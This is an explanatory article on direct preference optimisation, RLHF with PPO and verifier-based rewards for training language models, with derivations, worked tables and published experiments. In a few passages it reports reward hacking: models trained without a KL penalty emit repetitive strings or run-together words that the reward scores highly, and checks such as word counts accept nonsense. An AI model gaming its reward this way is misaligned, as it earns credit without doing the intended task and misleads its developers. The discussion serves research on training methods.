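# Direct preference optimisation, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and rewards computed by rules

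## Training a language model on preferences and on checked answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning on rule-based rewards are three methods used in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a language model that has learned to predict text into an assistant or a problem solver. DPO and RLHF start from judgements, usually people's, about which of two answers is better. The third method starts from a program that checks the model's answers.

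*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how developers have changed the mix of these methods. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) on example answers, then learned a reward and used it for reinforcement learning. By late 2024, open recipes such as Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, used example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning on checked answers, in that order. The Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning central to training its R1 model, released in January 2025. In 2026, several developers train many specialist models and merge them into one. Developers therefore often have to decide which method to use for which prompts, and in what order.

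### Policies, imitation and comparison

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt x, the model is therefore a probability distribution over answers y, written π(y|x) and called a policy in reinforcement learning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, set the problem up this way with a version of GPT-2. Post-training moves probability from some answers to others, and the methods differ in how they determine which answers should gain probability.

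The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or a stronger model write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each answer, token by token. This works well enough that most recipes still begin with it, but imitation has drawbacks. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the SFT loss does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym. It also rewards the model for reproducing poor demonstrations along with good ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, add that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not repeat it in half of its answers.

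Demonstrations are also expensive to collect, because they require people who can write good answers. Lambert says in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. For example, most readers can pick the better of two poems even if they couldn't write either.

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to give each answer a mark out of ten, but switched to asking which of four answers was best. Even good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the model's answers changed during training. When many marks bunched around 7 and 8, a careless labeller could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Comparisons are noisy too. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another on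 only about 73% of the comparisons they checked.

The usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers. A labeller marks the better answer as chosen and the worse one as rejected. These labels are relative, so the model can learn from a pair even if both answers are right or both are wrong. A program can label the pair instead of a person if the task has a structure the program can use. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The chosen answer obeys this constraint and the rejected answer ignores it.

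There is good evidence that training on comparisons can improve a model more than training on demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The test was not quite fair, because the labelling took thousands of hours and the team did not have the resources to put the same effort into better demonstrations and measure how much they would help.

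### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair covers only two answers, but RLHF also trains on answers that nobody has compared. It scores them with a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Developers often make the reward model from the SFT model by adding a single layer that outputs this number.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a labeller choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, through the logistic function:

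P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance for the answer with the higher reward rises to about 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen answer. The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, and about 1.31 if it is 1 lower, which leads to a stronger correction.

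The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Reward scores therefore have no natural zero (Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged 0). The derivation of DPO depends on being able to shift rewards in this way.

*Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with Lambert's book, lists ways in which real preferences break this strong assumption. They drift during labelling and depend on context and framing. On complex questions they can also be intransitive, so that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single set of scores can reproduce a cycle like that. DPO has the same problem because its standard form uses the same formula.

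### Reward minus a penalty for drift

Given a reward, the remaining step in RLHF is to make the policy produce answers that earn it. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and over answers sampled from the policy. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. A larger coefficient β penalises this divergence more strongly.

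β sets how much extra reward the policy must earn to offset its divergence from the reference model. Suppose the policy puts all its probability on one answer that the reference model would give once in a thousand tries. The divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, so this collapse improves the objective only if the answer's reward is more than 0.69 above the reference model's average. With β at 0.01, the required gain falls to 0.07, and a small error in the reward model is enough to produce it.

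The second term matters because the reward is only an estimate. If training maximises the learned reward alone, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that does not accomplish what the designer intended. In an extreme case, Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and asked a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, using a classifier of Amazon reviews in place of human judgement. The model gave three unrelated passages the same continuation, a string of words containing "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

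Stiennon and colleagues saw a more gradual version with a reward model trained on real preferences. They trained policies with different values of β and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. More of it made them worse while the predicted reward kept rising, and with the most optimisation the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. They argue that the penalty helps because it preserves variety in the answers and keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

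It is less clear how much of this applies when a program checks the answers. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, drops the penalty on the ground that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also omit it, and that checked rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned ones. But *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that lowering β usually increased drift and reduced the average score across its benchmarks, even though the reward came from a check. The penalty may have been preserving skills that the check did not measure.

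### Verifiers and rule-based rewards

A verifier is the program or model that decides whether an answer passes. A rule-based reward is a reward that a fixed procedure computes, in place of a learned preference score. Three small cases cover most of what follows:

- The prompt is a maths problem with the known answer 1/2. The model must put its final answer in a box, and a program takes out the contents of the box and compares them with the key.
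- The prompt asks for a function that sorts a list. A program runs the function on a set of test inputs and pays the reward if every output is right.
- The prompt asks for a summary of at most 100 words. A program counts the words.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes checking boxed answers in maths and using a compiler to check competition programming, and adds an equally weighted reward for following the required format. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described the same kind of check, with test cases for programming problems from the site LeetCode. In the last training stage of *Tulu 3*, about half of the roughly 30,000 prompts had answers checked for their form, such as word count.

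*Tulu 3* also gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR uses the RLHF objective above but replaces r(x, y) with a function v(x, y) that returns a fixed amount for a correct answer (10 in *Tulu 3*) and 0 for an incorrect one. *DAPO* uses 1 and −1. The policy learns about quality only from whether an answer passes or fails.

These rules check less than they appear to. A rule that counts words can give a hundred words of nonsense the same reward as a good summary. A checker that compares strings may reject 0.5 when the key is 1/2, an example that *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses to introduce its survey of verifier errors. Rejecting a correct answer is called a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is called a false positive.

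Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers into answer checkers, checkers that execute the answer by running a program or checking a formal proof, and language models that judge an answer against a reference. Such a language model's judgment is not strictly a rule-based reward, because no fixed procedure produces it.

The phrase "rule-based reward" can also mean a reward based on written rules of behaviour, such as "refusals should contain a short apology". OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses it this way. In its method, a language model estimates how likely an answer is to fit each description, a small linear formula combines the estimates, and the result is added to an ordinary reward model's score. DeepMind's Sparrow was an earlier, related system. According to *AutoRule* (2025), Sparrow's researchers wrote the rules, human raters marked violations,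 and a model trained on those marks supplied the reward. In both systems the rule is a sentence that a person or model has to interpret, whereas in the debate over RLVR it is a procedure that gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same answer.

### Where the training answers come from

Besides choosing where the reward comes from, developers choose how out of date the copy of the policy that generates answers can become. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice with one number, s, which is how many times the policy is updated before its weights are copied to the model that generates answers.

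In offline training, s is infinite. The developer samples all the answers once, before training starts, and the policy keeps learning from them no matter how much it changes. In online training, s is 1, and every update uses answers from the current policy. Semi-online training uses values in between; Lanchantin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100. Larger values make training more efficient because the machines that generate answers can work in parallel without waiting for each update.

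DPO began as an offline method and PPO, the classical algorithm of RLHF, as an online one, but DPO can also be run online. Its loss needs only a pair of answers, whatever their source, and Lanchantin and colleagues ran it at every setting of s.

"Online" can also refer to the human labels. Ziegler and colleagues used the word for collecting new comparisons during training. In a typical RLHF run with a finished reward model, the answers are online because the policy writes new ones at every step, but the labels are offline because the scores come from judgements that people made earlier about other text.

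### What the three positions dispute

Supporters of DPO argue that training with one classification loss on preference pairs can replace RLHF, with no need for a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Defenders of RLHF reply that an explicit reward model, with reinforcement learning on answers the policy has just produced, gives better results and justifies the added complexity. Supporters of rule-based rewards would drop the learned reward wherever a program can check the answer, and use the result of the check as the reward. They commonly train with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt.

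DPO and RLHF have the same objective in theory, but researchers disagree about whether they reach the same policy with finite data and imperfect models. If RLHF does perform better, the cause might be the reinforcement learning or only the fresh samples, which DPO can also use. Rule-based rewards complicate the comparison, because a program that checks answers can also label pairs for DPO, and because DPO can either prepare a model for RLVR or replace it. The case for training on checked answers depends on how often the verifier is wrong, in which direction, and whether the policy can learn to exploit the mistakes.

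## The case for direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs reinforcement learning because a language model picks discrete tokens, and a reward can't be differentiated through those picks. Rafailov and colleagues argued that developers can skip this stage. For any known reward, a formula gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Solving that formula for the reward expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so developers can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs.

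The derivation takes four steps: find the best policy for a reward, solve that formula for the reward, substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model, and obtain a loss.

### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt x and suppose that every answer y has a known reward r(x, y). The RLHF objective is the average, over the policy's answers, of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

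Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the average of

log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the quantity in square brackets, which is the reference model's probability for each answer multiplied by exp(r/β). The bracketed numbers don't sum to 1, so they aren't a probability distribution yet. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), makes them one. It also shifts the average by log Z(x), but that amount is the same for every policy and has no effect on which policy is best. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

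π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds against any other answer by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with β equal to 1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy |
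|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The best policy still gives answer A, the worst of the three, 18% of the time, because dropping it would raise the divergence penalty by more than it would raise the reward. The objective is about 1.03 for this policy, 0.70 for the unchanged reference model, and 0.39 for a policy that always gives answer C.

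Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work. The formula is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every answer the model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers that are 100 tokens long, so nobody can compute the sum, even with a perfect reward model.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

The second step takes the logarithm of both sides and solves for the reward:

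r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the example, dividing each probability in the last column by its reference probability and taking the logarithm gives −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. These values are spaced 1 apart, like the original rewards. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, recovers those rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which can be computed for any answer by running each of the two models over the text once. The second term is still impractical to compute, but it adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt, so it affects neither the Bradley–Terry predictions nor the best policy.

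Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards in this form doesn't rule any out, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. Two reward functions are equivalent here if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Every family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that is β times a log-ratio between some policy and the reference model. Their paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this result.

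### From preferences to a loss

Substituting this expression for each reward in the Bradley–Terry formula makes the two copies of β · log Z(x) cancel:

P(A over B) = σ( β · log(π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β · log(π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)) )

Here σ is the logistic function. In the three-answer example, the chance that a labeller prefers C to B is σ(0.97 − (−0.03)), or σ(1), which is about 73%. The original rewards of 2 and 1 give the same figure.

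The last step replaces the unknown best policy π* with the policy in training, π, and fits it to the labellers' actual choices. For a pair with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, the loss is

−log σ( β · log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) )

This is the ordinary loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. Training minimises it by gradient descent on a fixed set of pairs. The cancellation also works when labellers rank more than two answers, under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry.

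The derivation assumes an ideal optimum, so DPO may not be equivalent to RLHF when the data or the model is limited. The derivation still gives DPO a justification that some similar methods lacked. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several from about the same time. SLiC-HF, for example, pushes the chosen answer's log-probability above the rejected one's by a fixed margin and adds an imitation term, with no reference model in the loss. RRHF avoids reinforcement learning but still uses a reward model to rank the answers.

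### What a training step does

Call the difference between the two implicit rewards the margin. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−margin) · [∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)]

Moving in the direction of the term in square brackets makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The factor σ(−margin) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

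Here is one pair with β at 0.1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and after some training its log-probabilities have moved as follows:

| Answer | Log-probability at the start | Log-probability now | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −40 | −43 | −3 | −0.3 |

At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero for every pair, whichever answer the reference model favours. The margin is therefore 0, the loss is log 2, or 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. After some training, the margin for this pair is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The loss has fallen to 0.474 and the weight to 0.38, so the pair still affects the model's updates, but less than before.

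The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 6.

The example also shows how β limits drift without an explicit penalty. The margin has to reach about 3 for the policy to predict the labeller's choice with 95% confidence. With β at 0.1, the gap between the two log-probabilities must move by about 30 from its starting value. With β at 0.5, it needs to move by only 6, so the policy can fit the same preferences while staying much closer to the reference model.

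Dropping the weight can leave the model unable to write coherent text. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the DPO weighting. When asked to summarise a forum post, the resulting model mostly repeated the word "when". They attribute this to lowering the log-probability of rejected answers without constraint. A log-probability can fall without limit, and the unweighted method keeps lowering it just as strongly after the model has learned to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one.

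### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the most controlled test, a version of GPT-2 had to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs in each set. They then did 22 training runs across the methods, varying how far each could move from the reference model, and measured the average true reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

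The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, with each method at its best sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into choosing tokens. At high temperatures, PPO's results could fall to the level of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model, which suggests that the rejected summaries contained useful information.

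The team also asked volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, and they preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The lead is modest, because sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way, and more after accounting for two people often judging the same pair. When GPT-4 made the same comparison, its choices depended on the wording of the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary and 47% when the prompt didn't mention concision. The team used the first prompt for its main results because it agreed better with people overall, but DPO's four-point lead on summarisation is smaller than the seven-point change from rewording the prompt.

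The team tested the summarisation models on unfamiliar text, using news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO's. DPO did better even though PPO had also trained on extra posts without preference labels.

The third task was dialogue, using a collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic in which people had marked the better of two final replies. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 rated better than the ones people had chosen. It did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method that takes far too much computation for everyday use.

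GPT-4 could misjudge these replies. In one example from the paper, a user asks for 7 plus 2. The DPO model answers nine, then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 picks the dataset's reply, "11", as the accurate one.

### What the PPO baselines leave in doubt

The sentiment result is odd. DPO and PPO had the same objective, and PPO had better information in the runs that used the classifier's own scores, because DPO learned only which of two answers scored higher. A good optimiser with the true reward should come close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. PPO did not, which is stronger evidence about how well it was working in these runs than about the value of a learned reward. The team had normalised the rewards and, in one version, tuned PPO's settings further, so the result supports the claim that PPO is hard to get right. It does not show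 how DPO compares with PPO when PPO is working well.

The dialogue comparison is weaker still because it includes no working PPO model. The team downloaded a PPO model but could find no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untrained base model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO.

Later work on the Reddit task suggests that PPO had room to improve. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation pipeline and documented more than 20 implementation details. Their best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. The base model, the judge (GPT-3.5) and the test posts all differed from those in the DPO paper, so this result is not directly comparable with PPO's 57% there, but the gap is large enough to make the original baseline look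 weak. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, also reported that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO in all their tests.

The same reproduction also shows why people wanted an alternative to PPO. Two of the PPO runs with a 1-billion-parameter model drifted very far from the reference model. They scored well on the training objective while producing strings of words run together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of the details on the list is a trick that makes sure each summary ends with an end-of-text marker, since the reward model's score is meaningless without one. DPO users don't have to deal with most of these problems.

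### Cost and tuning

PPO requires a lot of memory and computation, as Huang and colleagues explain. The training program usually holds three or four models in memory, and the policy has to generate new answers throughout training for the reward model to score. Standard DPO holds only two models, the policy and the reference model, and generates no answers during training.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, describe the whole training procedure in three steps:

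1. Compute the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the reference model.
2. Compute them under the policy.
3. Evaluate the loss, update the policy, and move on to the next pair.

Because the reference model never changes, a developer can do step 1 for the whole dataset in advance and store the results. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half. Anyone who can run supervised fine-tuning can also run direct preference optimisation. Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code, which subtract the rejected answer's log-probability from the chosen one's for each model, subtract the reference model's result from the policy's, multiply by β and take the negative log of the logistic function.

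Rafailov and colleagues also claimed that DPO needs almost no tuning, but this claim has held up less well than the rest of the case. Even in their own work, β was 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 by default, although they say they did not meaningfully tune it. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of β and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They compared the results using Elo ratings, which chess uses to turn wins and losses into points. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model rated below the SFT model.

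They also found no good shortcut for choosing the settings. The best ones for one model size or dataset did not reliably carry over to another. The loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide too, and for the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat performance. Stopping runs early did help, because results after 20 to 30% of a run already gave a useful ranking of the settings. DPO takes little enough compute that trying several settings is often practical, but a developer who runs it once with someone else's settings may get little benefit.

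### How DPO spread

The paper came out in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open and most open "aligned" models had only been through SFT. According to Lambert, people didn't find data and settings that made DPO work until about the autumn.

Zephyr, which a team at Hugging Face released in October 2023, was one of the first models to show how well direct preference optimisation could work. Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral 7B and used no human labels. Their pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. They took the best-rated answer as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times larger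 that Meta had trained with RLHF on a great deal of human feedback. Llama 2 Chat did slightly better than Zephyr on AlpacaEval, which also used GPT-4 as judge.

A model that learns from GPT-4's ratings has an obvious advantage when GPT-4 is the examiner, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their comparison of training stages is more informative, because all the versions share the same base model:

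| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 |
| SFT | 6.64 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best-rated answers | 6.19 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 |

Training the model further to imitate the best answers made it slightly worse, while DPO on pairs from the same dataset improved it. DPO without SFT failed badly, and the model struggled even to follow the format of a conversation. DPO therefore simplifies the training that comes after SFT but doesn't replace SFT.

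A month later, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO on a model with 70 billion parameters. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, say they chose DPO because it was simple to implement. They reused Zephyr's settings, which, to their surprise, worked at every model size they tried. This is consistent with what Mahadik and colleagues found later, since settings can work without being close to the best. Training the largest model took about seven days on a 512-core TPU system. The model won 95.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, up from 86.6% before DPO. However, its score fell from 53.6 to 35.8 on a test of question answering in many languages, which the preference data did not cover, and its average over all the tests fell slightly.

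Larger developers also adopted the method. The French company Mistral trained its Mixtral 8x7B chat model with SFT followed by DPO, and *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports an MT-Bench score of 8.30, the best of any open-weights model in December 2023. Meta's choice is stronger evidence, because Meta had the resources to use either method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team tried PPO too, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Meta modified the original method. It trained in several rounds, mostly using the latest preference data from the best models of earlier rounds, and excluded formatting tokens from the loss. Those tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the team suspected that DPO was pushing their probability up and down at the same time.

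DPO is still in use in 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained with an online version of DPO. The recipe also includes a stage of standard DPO on a fixed dataset. Lambert lists several other recent open models that use some form of DPO, including Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most large labs now have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models.

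## The case for a reward model and reinforcement learning

Standard DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset. As a policy improves, it writes answers unlike those in the dataset, and defenders of RLHF argue that a reward model is worth training because it can score those answers too. The policy can also be trained on prompts for which nobody has labelled any answers.

This only helps if the reward model generalises to new answers. Some evidence suggests that it does so better than DPO's implicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the two rewards fitted the training data about equally well, but in five tests on data from a different distribution, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*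 (2024), a DPO policy also tends to overfit noisy labels, which a separate reward model can smooth out.

### How PPO trains the policy

PPO is a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. In RLHF, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer a single score.
3. The training program subtracts the KL cost, which for each token is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of that token.
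4. A value network predicts, at each point in the answer, how much reward is still to come. Comparing these predictions with what happened gives each token an advantage, which is positive if the token turned out better than expected.
5. The program makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, and clips the update so that no batch changes the policy too much.

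Here is an answer of three tokens, with β at 0.1 and a score of 1 from the reward model:

| Token | Log-ratio to reference | Reward after KL cost | Predicted reward to come | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The advantage in the last column is the token's own reward, plus the next prediction, minus the current one. Token 2 gets most of the credit because the predicted reward rose from 0.50 to 0.80 once the policy had written it. In practice, PPO usually calculates the advantage over more than one token ahead, but the principle is the same. Training also updates the value network to bring its predictions closer to the rewards that follow.

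For the clipped update, let ρ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

ε is often 0.2. If token 2 had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it, the objective stops improving once that probability reaches 0.12. The clip only limits how far the policy moves from its recent self, so it can still travel a long way over many batches. The KL cost is what ties it to the reference model. Lambert contrasts this with DPO, where the dataset and β fix the final distance from the reference model in advance. An online run charges the cost on each new sample, and some runs adjust β as they go.

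The models that PPO normally has to hold in memory are:

- the policy, which training updates
- the value network, which training also updates
- the reward model, which stays frozen
- the reference model, which stays frozen

Some implementations save memory by combining the policy and value network in one model, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) did. The time needed to generate answers is harder to avoid. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used roughly 14 times as much machine time.

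### Why DPO can favour answers absent from the data

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO has a more fundamental weakness than its lack of fresh samples, because policies that favour answers absent from the preference data can minimise its loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the only preference pair marks A as better than B. The reference model gives A half the time, B half the time, and never gives C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, and is lowest when B's probability is zero. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives A. The RLHF objective rules out the first policy because the KL penalty for giving C would be infinite.

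They prove that every policy that is optimal for a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, and use this example to show that the converse is false. The example depends on the reference model giving C a probability of exactly zero, which language models don't do and which the derivation of DPO excludes. There is still a practical problem, because offline DPO never samples C, so nothing in the training corrects the policy if it shifts probability to C. PPO would eventually sample C and penalise the policy for it.

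In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, both the learned reward model and DPO overrated some answers that the data did not cover. DPO raised the probability of one of these answers from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept their probability low, which the team attributes to the KL penalty.

### The head-to-head studies of 2024

Xu and colleagues then compared PPO and DPO on real data. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with Llama 2 7B as the base model, GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap was much larger on a safety dataset, where PPO's replies were safe 99.5% of the time and DPO's 55.4%.

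Much of DPO's deficit there came from a mismatch between the starting model and the data. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of DPO on answers written by the policy itself and labelled by a reward model reached 99.9%, although the replies were still less helpful than PPO's.

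The dialogue results are similar. A reward model not used in training scored DPO at 0.611, iterated DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Iteration closed over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, so PPO's advantage over *offline* DPO is a poor measure of how much PPO itself contributes. Iterated DPO still needs a reward model, though, so this is a weak argument against using one.

The study's most striking results are on programming, where the reward was whether the code passed its tests. They are therefore not evidence about learned rewards, but they do show how much PPO depends on its implementation. On the easiest problems in the APPS benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% after SFT. A basic version of PPO with a small batch cut that to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought it to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%.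 Iterated DPO scored 34.2%, so a team that had stopped at the basic version of PPO would have concluded that DPO was better.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested learned rewards more directly. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and with PPO on the same five preference datasets, one at a time, and scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher than DPO with all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average, with margins from 0.1 to 1.2.

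PPO's average lead of 2.3 points over DPO on safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe and PPO did less damage. On average, PPO was also 2.9 points better at coding, with gains on every dataset, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness.

The study also changed the other parts of the recipe one at a time, starting with UltraFeedback, the best of the 14 datasets that the team tried with DPO:

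| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Train the SFT model with DPO | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| Use PPO instead of DPO | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Use a 70B reward model instead of a 13B one | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Add maths and coding prompts to the mix | 62.8 | 62.4 |

The choice of data mattered most. With DPO, the worst dataset gave an average score of 51.5, which is 9.5 points lower than with UltraFeedback and worse than no preference training. A developer with mediocre data would probably gain more from better data than from switching to PPO.

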